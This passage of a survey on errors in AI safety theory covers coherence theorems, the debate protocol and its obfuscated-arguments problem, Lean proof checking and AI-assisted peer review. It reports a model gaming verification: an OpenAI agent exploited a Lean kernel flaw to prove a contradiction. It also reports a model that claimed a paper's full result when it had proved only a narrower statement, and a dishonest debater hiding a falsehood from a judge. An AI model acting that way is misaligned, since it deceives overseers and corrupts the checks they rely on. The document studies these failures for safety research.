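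| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar results from other axioms | They do not mention dominated strategies either |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose probabilities break the usual rules can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It constrains beliefs, not preferences |
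| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | It assumes two of the four axioms from the start |

Much of the argument depends on completeness, one of the four axioms. It requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose something can still violate this axiom, because Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. If you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may leave you still unable to choose. In that case you have a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

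Philosophers have tried to show that gaps can leave an agent with an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it turned down. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. Somebody offers it A, and if it declines, it can choose between A− and B. It may decline A, since it does not prefer A to B, and then take A−, since it does not prefer B to A−. It ends up with the egg alone when it could have had the egg and a dollar, so it has pursued a dominated strategy.

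Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing anything you consider worse than an option you have already turned down. An agent that has turned down A must then take B rather than A−. This does not go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B. Thornley argued that an agent following the policy avoids every trap of this kind if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. It avoids dominated strategies but cannot be described as maximising expected utility. If he is right, the first premise is false as well as unsupported.

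The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had described a stronger trap in a 2022 book, one that forces an agent with incomplete preferences into a loss. It relies on the principle that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead, so an agent should ignore what it turned down earlier. Thornley replied that, whether or not this is a rule of rationality, there is little reason to expect every advanced AI system to obey it. An agent that can remember its past offers has a good reason to take them into account.

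Thornley had shown a draft to colleagues in a philosophy fellowship. After he published the post, commenters argued at length, much of the time about the title. Several objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is obviously a theorem about coherence. One said the title was like announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of the famous ones do not always hold. Thornley replied that people could call whatever they liked a coherence theorem, but that it was still a mistake to cite any of these results for the claim in the first premise. His appendix quotes fourteen texts that he thought had made this mistake. A critic answered that hardly any of the people quoted believed that every advanced AI system must be a perfect maximiser. Thornley said he was attacking a weaker claim, that every agent which is not a maximiser will pursue a dominated strategy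 in at least one situation.

Other objections concerned the policy itself. One commenter described a case in which following it would be a mistake. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a gamble that will probably pay $100, but the agent is unlucky and gets $1. Somebody then offers the agent $49 for the $1. The policy forbids the exchange, because $49 is worse than the $50 the agent turned down. Thornley accepted the objection and amended the policy so that it applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

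A more serious objection was that an agent following the policy will eventually look like a maximiser. Once it has turned down A for B, it has to act as if it prefers B to A−, and each such choice makes it behave more like an agent with complete preferences. One reply in the thread conceded that the agent must act as if its preferences were complete after a wide enough variety of choices, but pointed out that this might take a very long time or never happen. The difference from a maximiser is therefore real for a short-lived agent, but Thornley's point may matter less in practice for one that trades constantly for years.

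Another commenter argued that decision theory is about behaviour, so gaps in an agent's preferences are irrelevant if its actions fit some utility function. Thornley replied with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about the sequence of swaps. An observer must decide what the agent's preferences are about before predicting whether it will stop, and can then detect gaps from the outside.

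Some readers accepted the logic but still believed the conclusion. They thought that maximisers are a simple and natural kind of agent, and that a capable system would work out whether it preferred the egg or the album. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how AI systems will develop, and no theorem supports it.

The criticism led people to look for the missing theorem. In August 2024 Wentworth and Lorell, who later published the false resampling theorem, posted *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. It covers an agent that cares about the state at some final time, in a world where each action fully determines what happens next. The general question is still disputed. LessWrong's index page *Coherence Arguments* lists both Thornley's post and Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier essay in favour of coherence arguments, each with a score of 158. Thornley has meanwhile developed his objection into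 a proposal, arguing that incomplete preferences could help designers build agents that do not resist shutdown.

### Debates that an honest player can lose

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems with greater knowledge than their own. Two systems would debate a question, and a human judge would decide which one won. The judge would not need to understand the whole subject, because the debaters would narrow their disagreement to a single step that the judge could check.

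"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with a theorem about a judge who has limited time. Alone, such a judge can check claims that have short proofs. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can get correct answers to a much larger class of problems, including some whose proofs would be astronomically long. The theorem is valid, but real debaters do not have the unlimited computing power that perfect play may require.

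OpenAI researchers later ran debates between people, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described a way for the dishonest side to win, called the **obfuscated arguments problem**. The dishonest debater divides a false claim into many parts, exactly one of which is false, so that neither debater can find the false one. The honest debater knows that something is wrong but cannot show the judge where.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with an example about prime numbers, which it credits to Barnes. Suppose one debater falsely claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were prime, no whole number from 2 to 89 would divide it. The debater splits this into nine claims: no number from 2 to 9 divides it, none from 10 to 19 does, and so on up to 89. The first eight claims are true, but the last is false because 8,051 is 83 times 97. With a number this small, the opponent can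 find the 83 by trying every possibility.

With a number of several hundred digits, the honest debater can quickly show that the number isn't prime but may have no practical way to find a factor, and so has to guess which range to challenge. If there are 1,000 ranges, the guess will be wrong 999 times in 1,000, and the debate then moves to a range about which the dishonest debater is telling the truth. The honest debater nearly always loses, even though the dishonest debater doesn't know where the false part is either.

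In the 2025 protocol, the first debater, called the prover, still divides the problem into parts. The second, called the estimator, gives a probability for each part instead of having to pick out the false one. The prover then has to find a part where the estimate is wrong. In the example, the estimator could say that each of the 1,000 ranges is 99.9% likely to contain no factor. A prover who cannot find the factor cannot tell which estimate to challenge, so hiding the flaw from everyone no longer helps. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimate will be off by at most one divided by the square of the number of parts, or one in a million here.

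This repair assumes computational indistinguishability, which means that a debater with limited computing power cannot tell the estimates from correct ones. Its guarantee also requires the argument to be stable, which means roughly that small changes in the estimates for the parts do not overturn the answer to the whole. The argument about prime numbers is not stable, because a number is prime only if every range is free of factors. The difference between 99.9% and 100% therefore decides the question. An honest debater whose only argument is like this one may still be unable to convince the judge.

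The 2018 theorem required debaters with unlimited computing power, which no AI system will have. The 2025 protocol requires questions that have stable arguments, which some questions may lack. This is an improvement because researchers can check whether people already support the answers to a particular kind of question with arguments that survive small errors. The protocol does not show how often the important questions about an AI system's work have such arguments.

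### How the four criticisms compare

| Claim | Had referees passed the original? | Who objected, and where | Time to the objection | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI is Pareto optimal | Yes, for a 2002 conference on learning theory | Leike and Hutter, in a paper | 13 years | True of every policy, so no longer a mark of quality |
| Most goals favour seeking power | Yes, at NeurIPS in 2021 | Turner, in papers, an interview and a post; Thorstad, in papers | About 3 years for Turner's main revision, at least 4 for Thorstad | Theorems stand, relevance to trained systems disputed |
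| Capable agents must maximise expected utility | Mostly not, since it spread through essays and posts | Thornley, in a forum post | About 15 years | Disputed |
| Debate favours honesty | No, it circulated as a preprint | Barnes, after trials with human debaters | 2 years | Repaired in theory, under new assumptions |

The two peer-reviewed claims were no safer from this kind of criticism than the two unreviewed ones. Referees who check a proof look for false steps, and these proofs had none. To catch the problem with Pareto optimality, a referee would have had to ask for an example of a policy that isn't Pareto optimal. That kind of question is easy to ask and works for many definitions. If nobody can describe an agent that isn't "optimal", or a situation that isn't "fair", a theorem that uses the word may establish very little.

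Finding the mistake about coherence theorems took even less skill, since anyone could have read the theorems. It probably lasted so long because people relied on one another's summaries. Some of the texts in Thornley's appendix are explanations for beginners, and a reader who has just learned that a "family" of difficult theorems supports a conclusion has little reason to look up each one. By 2023, critics had already attacked other steps of the argument, including the step from maximising utility to dangerous behaviour, while accepting that the theorems existed.

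Debate is the only one of the four cases in which an experiment exposed the flaw, and it had the shortest delay. People could play the debaters long before any AI system was good enough to do so. There is no similar stand-in for AIXI or for an agent with every option open to it, so critics of those theorems had only arguments.

In three of the cases, the original researchers helped revise their own work. Hutter helped prove that his standard was trivial, Turner extended his theorems and then questioned their importance, and Irving worked on the 2025 repair. This may have made the revisions easier to accept. The coherence dispute had no single author who could concede, because many people had repeated the claim in slightly different words. Each could reply that Thornley had refuted someone else's version.

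All these corrections appeared in new papers and posts, while the old ones remained in place. The 2025 work on debate starts from the obfuscated arguments problem, so specialists have clearly taken it into account. The record is more mixed for corrections to the power-seeking theorems. In 2026 Thorstad still chose the 2021 paper as the leading formal case for power-seeking, and found that most of the later theorems build on its model. The version of that paper in the NeurIPS proceedings includes the theorems and their original discussion, but not the footnote about trained agents or Turner's later writing.

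## Checking by software: proof assistants and language models

Proof assistants, such as Lean and HOL, are programs that check each step of a proof written in a formal language. A proof assistant would have rejected the false proof of the resampling theorem, but it would have accepted Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, because every step of that proof is valid. Researchers also use language models to look for errors in ordinary manuscripts. A model can flag a questionable assumption as well as a faulty step, but it can also miss a mistake or report one that isn't there.

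### A three-line proof in Lean

Part of the off-switch theorem fits into three lines of Lean:

```
theorem waiting_is_no_worse (u : ℝ) :
    u ≤ max u 0 :=
  le_max_left u 0
```

The first line names the theorem and lets u, the value of the agent's action to the human, be any real number. The second line states that u is at most the larger of u and 0, which means waiting is worth at least as much as acting. The third line proves this by citing a fact from Mathlib, Lean's main library of checked mathematics, that the first of two numbers never exceeds the larger of the two. A few more lines would extend the theorem from single values to averages.

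If the author replaced ≤ with <, a tired referee could easily miss the change, but Lean would reject the proof because the cited fact allows equality and the new claim does not. No other proof would work, since the new claim is false when u is 1.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that Lean represents a theorem as a type and a proof as an object that must have that type. Programming languages use types similarly, to stop people from adding a number to a name. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof has the right type. Language models and other software can help find the proof, but the kernel checks it whoever wrote it. A reader therefore has to trust a small amount of code instead of the author.

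That code can have bugs. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug that an OpenAI model had helped find. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more flaws, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to prove a contradiction in two ways. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could have "proved" any theorem. An honest author is unlikely to run into such a flaw by accident, but a model trained to get proofs past the checker might learn to use one. Even with a perfect kernel, a reader has to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, which Lean cannot prove about itself. The same limit applied to Fallenstein and Kumar's self-updating program.

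Authors can also leave gaps on purpose. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and an added axiom can assume the hard part of a theorem. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, so a careful reader checks that list before accepting that Lean has verified a result.

### Whether the definitions mean what the author says

The three-line theorem contains the same idealisation as the off-switch model. The expression "max u 0" describes a human who always presses the switch at the right time, but Lean treats u only as a number. Lean would still accept the proof if the author renamed the theorem "advanced_AI_accepts_shutdown".

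Translating a paper's claim into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean can change what the claim means. Suppose a paper claims that a single overseer catches every lie an agent tells. A translator might instead write that for every lie there is an overseer who catches it. This statement is much weaker, because it allows a different overseer to catch each lie. Lean would certify a correct proof of the weaker statement, and readers might think it had certified the paper's claim.

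*AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for translating proofs into Lean, points out that no algorithm can determine in general whether a formal statement matches its source, so someone or something has to judge. Professionals also make mistakes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes formal statements that do not match the intended problems in Lean problem sets that researchers use to test theorem-proving systems. Language models caught most of the mismatches but also raised many false alarms. They did best when a definition visibly differed from the original, and worse when they had to work out whether the Lean code preserved the mathematical intent.

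People still have much less to read when Lean checks the proofs. *EconCSLib* (2026) presents an AI-written Lean library for research in economics and computation. A person checks the definitions and theorem statements, and Lean checks the proofs, which may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. The aim is to let researchers formalise their own papers without learning Lean. According to the paper, a human who can read Lean can check the statements reasonably quickly, but a researcher who cannot read it has to rely on the AI's explanations.

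### Formalised safety theory

Few formalisations of safety theory appear to have been published. Fallenstein and Kumar's work in HOL is an early example, and Lorell's August 2026 proof about natural latents is a recent one. Lorell's is more useful as an example of correction because it replaced a proof that had failed.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which featured in the dispute over coherence. Mathematicians had long accepted the theorem, so the formal proof adds little confidence that it is true. But it could have helped in that dispute, because a Lean statement has to list every assumption. Readers would have seen that completeness is one of the axioms and that the statement contains nothing about dominated strategies.

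The paper also overclaims by presenting the work as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. It defines an aligned AI system partly as one that avoids catastrophic outcomes. Lean can derive consequences from that definition, but it cannot show that any real system satisfies it. The paper describes this as turning safety into "a quantifiable property", although the difficult part is finding out whether a trained system has that property.

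Researchers have also formalised results that safety theorists borrow. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* covers part of the mathematics of how agents learn from rewards. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an AI-maintained archive of formal mathematics, cites a Lean treatment of Aumann's agreement theorem by Ruize Chen and colleagues. The theorem says that if two people start with the same probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal.

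### Translating a whole paper

Statistics provides better evidence that formalisation exposes errors. She and Wang (2026) say in *KAPPA* that an expert can take weeks to formalise one statistics paper. Their software, also called KAPPA, uses language models to do most of this work. One agent translates a result into Lean, another compares the translation with the printed text, and then a third tries to prove it. KAPPA records a fingerprint of the approved statement so no agent can swap it for an easier one undetected.

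The agents must follow the paper's own proof. If they could use any proof they liked, a success would not show that the printed argument works. KAPPA then gives each result one of these verdicts:

- **Verified unconditionally:** the paper's proof works.
- **Verified conditionally:** the proof works if certain listed facts are true, such as a lemma cited from elsewhere.
- **Issue recorded:** the statement is false or ambiguous, or its proof has a gap, and a second agent has confirmed the problem.
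- **Unfinished:** the check stopped for a stated reason.

A conditional verdict would have been appropriate for Wentworth and Lorell's larger theorem in August 2025. It would have listed the resampling bound as still unchecked, even if the rest of the argument had passed.

She and Wang tested KAPPA on three published papers, using versions that predate the authors' corrections. They withheld the corrections from the agents and blocked network access. In all three, KAPPA found the known error at the step identified in the correction, along with other problems that She and Wang confirmed by hand.

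One of the errors was in a paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples. Its authors had called a corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem, but the theorem requires a limit on how fast a certain gradient grows. KAPPA proved in Lean that this condition fails when a parameter called β is between 2 and about 2.58, which the corollary covers. The authors had posted a correction describing the same range, seven years after the paper.

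She and Wang also wrote short papers with deliberate flaws and an answer key. One contains a lemma that holds for every number strictly between 0 and 1 but fails at 0 and 1, and the wording leaves unclear whether those endpoints are included. KAPPA proved the lemma without the endpoints, refuted it with them, and reported the ambiguity. Checking the paper, which has six results, took 75 minutes and cost $14.74. KAPPA could handle the ambiguous phrase "accepts the off switch" in the off-switch theorem the same way.

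The same language model did worse when She and Wang gave it Lean and the published papers without KAPPA's procedure. It sometimes proved a narrower statement than the paper's but reported the paper's full result as proved. KAPPA avoided this error in their tests, but it relies on other language models to compare the Lean statements with the text, so a person still has to read the main statements. She and Wang also tested it on only three papers, which they chose because the papers already had public corrections.

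### AI reviews at AAAI-26

In most checking by language models, the model reads a manuscript and writes comments as a referee would, without any formal proof. AAAI, a large general conference on AI, tried this for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI gave no scores or recommendations to accept or reject. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered by providing free use of its models.

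The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in stages. It could run Python code to test mathematical claims, which let it look for counterexamples. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs, each about one human or AI review. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in identifying technical errors, where AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored worse on avoiding technical errors of their own, giving helpful suggestions and keeping minor issues in proportion.

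| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It was useful (all respondents) | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| It found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching (reviewers and chairs) | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It missed points that a human would probably have caught (reviewers and chairs) | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper (reviewers and chairs) | 13.8% | 55.6% |

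These ratings measure respondents' opinions of the reviews, not the number of real errors the reviews found. A reviewer can be impressed by a detailed objection to a lemma without working through the lemma, and an author may give a low rating to a correct objection that is fatal to the paper. The survey was voluntary, and different people rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. This difference can skew the comparison because authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did.

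### Feedback on reviews, and agreement with human ratings

In a 2025 trial, ICLR used a language model to improve human reviews rather than to write additional ones. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes how the organisers randomly chose reviews to receive private feedback about an hour after the reviewer submitted them. The model commented on more than 20,000 reviews, and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

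The Alignment Journal's founders, in a survey of AI tools for peer review, summarise a trial in which a language model gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. Evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The model checked for vague comments, rude language and objections that the paper had already answered. The trial therefore shows that a model can make reviews clearer and more specific, but it does not show that a model helps reviewers find false theorems.

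The founders also describe a small comparison by The Unjournal, based on 33 to 45 pairs of human and model evaluations. The strongest models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with one another. The founders call the results very preliminary. With 40 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Agreement is also a poor test of whether a model detects errors, because a model and a human who both miss a false lemma can give the paper the same high rating.

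### Tests with known errors

Researchers measure how well models find errors by giving them papers with known errors. Biswas and colleagues used a model to insert errors into accepted AAAI papers, producing 783 altered versions. Their review system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking for a review. It found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. Respondents to the survey likewise complained most often about weak judgement of novelty and importance.

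Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If the same holds for mathematics, models may have trouble noticing that a theorem is missing an assumption, though they can often find a clue in the proof, where a step no longer follows without it.

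Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, which an author missed while trying to avoid them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 100 mathematics papers from arXiv whose authors later announced a correction to a particular result. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, missed about 40% of the 109 known errors after eight attempts at each paper. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, although some may have been right, since the authors may not have found every error.

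Barkallah and colleagues improved the results by having the model rewrite each proof as separate blocks, state each block's premises and conclusion in ordinary language, and then check the blocks one at a time. In one proof from a mathematics competition, an earlier step had shown that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but a later step assumed that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. The mismatch was easier to see once the two claims were next to each other.

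On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, the same small model found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight attempts, with or without the blocks. Barkallah and colleagues counted a step as wrong if any attempt flagged it, so each extra attempt could catch more errors but also add false alarms. With the blocks, the model wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

They also tested a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed. With the block method it found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were correct. But the test excluded proofs on which the referees disagreed.

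*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports the highest detection rate, from a test on 21 research-level proofs. A system that checked each step separately flagged all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. It rejected the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. One proof's stated condition on a matrix allowed zeros on the diagonal, so a step that inverted the diagonal entries could fail. Experts in the field would normally assume that those entries were positive. The paper does not count the three rejections as arbitrary, but an author would still have had to respond to them.

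| Material | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps in 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems | About 90% after eight attempts | 28% fewer per proof with the block method than without it |
| 109 errors that authors corrected in 100 mathematics papers | About 60% after eight attempts | Several unmatched objections per paper, some possibly right |
| 24 errors in 16 AI-written proofs | 66% | 23% of objections |
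| 10 invalid and 11 valid research-level proofs | All 10 invalid proofs | 3 of the 11 valid proofs not passed |
| 783 errors planted in AI papers | 64% | Not measured |
| 100 errors planted in psychology papers | 30 to 71, depending on the system | Not measured |

False alarms matter because most theorems an editor sees are probably true. Suppose 10 of 100 theorems are false, and a model catches 8 of them but also rejects 12% of the true ones. It will reject about 11 true theorems, so more than half of its rejections will be wrong. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 had a false-alarm rate of 12% on one set of proofs in a simple formal language. DeepSeek-V3, an older model, rejected all 247 correct proofs in the set, and would have had a perfect detection rate on a test with only incorrect proofs.

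A language model's objection can be much easier to check if it includes a counterexample. Gillen and Harwood took several days to confirm their natural latents counterexample, but they were checking numbers rather than weighing opinions.

An author who asks a model to fill in a missing lemma runs the opposite risk of getting a convincing proof of something false. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that alters claims from real abstracts to make them false and measures how often models produce supposed proofs of them.

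These tests provide little evidence about how well modelling errors are detected. A researcher can plant a wrong sign in a proof and know exactly what a correct review should contain. Planting a bad idealisation is much harder because experts may not all agree that it is an error, as in the long disputes over power-seeking and coherence.

### The Alignment Journal's planned tools

The Alignment Journal's founders do not plan to ban authors or reviewers from using AI. They expect alignment researchers to use language models anyway, so they want to focus on tools that individuals could not easily set up themselves.

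They make an exception for new submissions, which vary widely in quality. They plan to have a model look for mistakes that an editor can verify, such as a mathematical error or a failure to address a standard counterargument. The model should be able to quote a paragraph or two and explain the problem clearly enough for the editor to agree with confidence. At first, only the editor would see the model's report. If the reports prove accurate, the journal might automatically return flagged papers to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any valid problems. The founders acknowledge that this would shift work onto authors and would be fair only if the flagged problems were consistently real and important.

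They may also buy reports from a commercial service such as Refine, at about $30 each. When they wrote the plan, they knew of no systematic, independent comparison of these services with each other or with human reviewers. Litvak's test provides some evidence about Refine, which found the most errors that every other system missed, but at a high cost per error.

Referees would see the AI report only after filing their own, because otherwise they might look only at what the AI had noticed. The AAAI survey suggests a reason to keep the two readings separate. If humans and models catch different errors, an editor learns more from two separate readings than from a human reading guided by the model. A referee may have to return to the paper when the AI report raises something new, but the founders accept this disadvantage. Journals commonly follow the same rule for showing referees one another's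 reports.

The journal also wants to use a language model to suggest referees. Conventional software relies heavily on citations, so it can miss the link between two groups that study the same problem under different names and never cite each other. A language model might connect an economist's work on contracts to a paper about off switches. A bad suggestion does little harm, because the editor can dismiss it in seconds. Few people can judge any given theory paper, so suggesting referees could be one of the most useful applications of the model, even if it never checks a proof.

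The founders are also considering private feedback on draft reviews, like ICLR's, and a proposal for an AI to arbitrate between authors and reviewers. Supporters of arbitration argue that it is easier to follow a dispute in which both sides explain themselves than to review the paper from scratch. Their experiments used a single real ICLR rejection. The founders think arbitration is much more promising for factual disputes than for questions of importance, which depend on judgement that experts find hard to put into words.

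### Proofs produced faster than people can read them

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

A referee who spent a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need nearly 14 years to read them all. Lean can greatly reduce that work for manuscripts with formal proofs, because a reader can concentrate on the definitions and the statement of the theorem. For the others, either a person has to read the argument, or a language model can read it and a person has to check its objections.

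OpenAI's manuscripts are about mathematics, but models could produce theorems about idealised agents in the same way. Lean could confirm that hundreds of them follow from their assumptions. Safety researchers would still have to decide which assumptions describe systems that anyone might build, and the few people able to do this already have more papers than they can read.

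## How often errors are found, and what can be estimated about the rest

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of errors in theoretical safety research. Such a count would require sampling theorems and arguments, having qualified people check each one, and recording which held up and which failed. The pilot study of ten alignment papers measured only whether anyone had independently verified the work. The available evidence is a small number of known corrections in safety theory and some better measurements from mathematics and machine learning.

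### Why known corrections do not give a rate

The number of corrections doesn't reveal the error rate unless we also know how many results were checked, and that is hard to know because readers who check a proof and find it sound seldom say so. Suppose authors on a forum have posted 200 theorems and corrected 10. If careful readers checked all 200, about 5% were wrong. If they checked only 20, half of those were wrong, and nobody knows how many of the other 180 are.

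Readers are also more likely to check proofs that have attracted attention. Gillen and Harwood worked through the resampling proof because it supported a result that had carried a bounty. More of the known errors will therefore come from popular work, even if it is no worse than the rest. Other errors leave no public record because a colleague catches them in a draft, or because the author corrects a post without noting the change.

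Withdrawals from arXiv show how much a count of corrections depends on authors' habits. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 papers withdrawn by September 2024. They attributed 6,018 of the withdrawals, about 40%, to critical errors, a category that includes failed proofs. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 2.6 million papers arXiv had received by then.

The rate of withdrawal for any reason was 8.0% in differential geometry, 4.7% in combinatorics and 1.3% in machine learning. These rates don't reliably show how often researchers in each field make mistakes, because a geometer whose main proof fails may have nothing left to publish, while a machine learning paper with a broken lemma still has its experiments.

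The withdrawal notices are often too vague to show what went wrong. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* used these withdrawals in 2025 to test language models, but kept only 1,225 of the 6,018 cases, partly for this reason.

### What one careful reviewer found in algebra

The best-known figure for errors in mathematics papers comes from one reader, George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley. He reviewed 84 papers for *Mathematical Reviews*, which prints short assessments of published journal articles. According to Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Bergman was one of the few reviewers there who read the papers carefully.

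Lamport, a computer scientist, went through the reviews and counted a paper as wrong if a proof or result contained an incorrect statement that the author had believed. He excluded typing errors and mistakes that were easy to correct. By this standard, 28 of the 84 papers (33%) contained an error, including 11 (13% of all the papers) with an incorrect result.

Errors also spread from paper to paper. Bergman reported incorrect results in eight of the first 51 papers, and two of those eight were wrong because they relied on other papers in which he had found mistakes.

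Lamport warns that the sample is not random and that his classification is subjective. He is somewhat reassured that he classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors both times. But he admits that he could not decide about one review the second time and put it in the category that reproduced his earlier total, so the match is slightly weaker evidence that his classification is consistent.

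Lamport also overstated the finding in talks for years. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologised for saying that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. He should have said "incorrect proofs or theorems", which is a much weaker claim because many theorems with faulty proofs turn out to be true.

He searched the web for other data and found one relevant paper, which counted published errata. Its author acknowledged that mathematicians report few errors that way.

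A third is a reasonable first guess for the share of long, proof-heavy safety papers that contain a proof error. The true share could be higher, because much safety theory has not passed through a journal as all of Bergman's papers had, or lower, because many safety theorems have shorter proofs than a typical algebra paper. Lamport knew of no reason to expect other fields of mathematics to differ much, but he had no data from them. The figure can't be used to estimate how common modelling errors are, because a theorem about rings doesn't have to represent anything outside mathematics.

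### Errors that formalisation exposes

Translating a theorem into Lean can expose slips that a sympathetic reader would pass over. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the statements of the main results, but not the proofs, from 50 papers published since 2020 in the Annals, one of the top mathematics journals. They reviewed the translations themselves, then had language models audit them.

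In 7 of the 50 papers, the audit found a theorem that is false as printed because it lacks a necessary assumption. One such theorem gives an upper limit that includes the logarithm of a certain number. If that number is 1, its logarithm is 0 and so is the limit, but the quantity it should limit is always greater than 0. The theorem needs to assume that the number is at least 2. This error resembles the tie in the off-switch theorem and is just as easy to repair. Browning and colleagues call nearly all such slips trivial.

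The results themselves have held up well. By 2 October 2026, people had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 statements, as corrected. These proofs may differ from the printed ones.

The audit also found mistakes in 11 of the translations, which mathematicians experienced in Lean had already reviewed by hand. This helps measure how much careful specialists miss, although translating a theorem is a different task from checking its proof.

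Browning and colleagues started with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean, so the 7 in 50 is not a rate for the journal as a whole. It may also be a poor guide to safety theory. An expert in combinatorics can supply a trivial missing assumption from habit, but in a paper about shutdown, the missing assumption could be that the human never makes a mistake, and readers would disagree about whether that is trivial.

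Research on economics and computation is closer to safety theory because it also models agents with goals. *EconCSLib* reports no fatal mistakes so far in the papers its Lean project has formalised. It doesn't give an error rate, but it does report several small errors that authors could patch, unstated assumptions, and true theorems with incorrect proofs. A language model found new proofs for those theorems.

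A much larger study, Rivin's *From Euler to Today* (2025), is less useful. It used language models to look for errors in tens of thousands of mathematics papers and reports rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field, but gives no figures for how often the models were right. It also gives the rate for category theory as 6.1% in one place and 0% in another, and the number of papers as over 37,000 in the abstract and over 65,000 in the conclusion.

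### Errors in published AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) took more care over validation in *To Err Is Human*. They sampled 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR, a machine learning journal, and ran each through a checker built on GPT-5. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as invalid derivations, miscalculations and wrong references. A second copy tried to remove false alarms and flagged the mistakes that might change a result or mislead a typical reader.

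The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were mathematical. It flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers.

The researchers tested these flags in two ways:

- They read all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They had drawn the 60 from papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, so the figure may not apply to the others.
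- They planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them on average, and 67% of the mathematical ones.

If both percentages applied to the whole sample, each paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.6). This estimate is rough because the 60% comes from planted mistakes.

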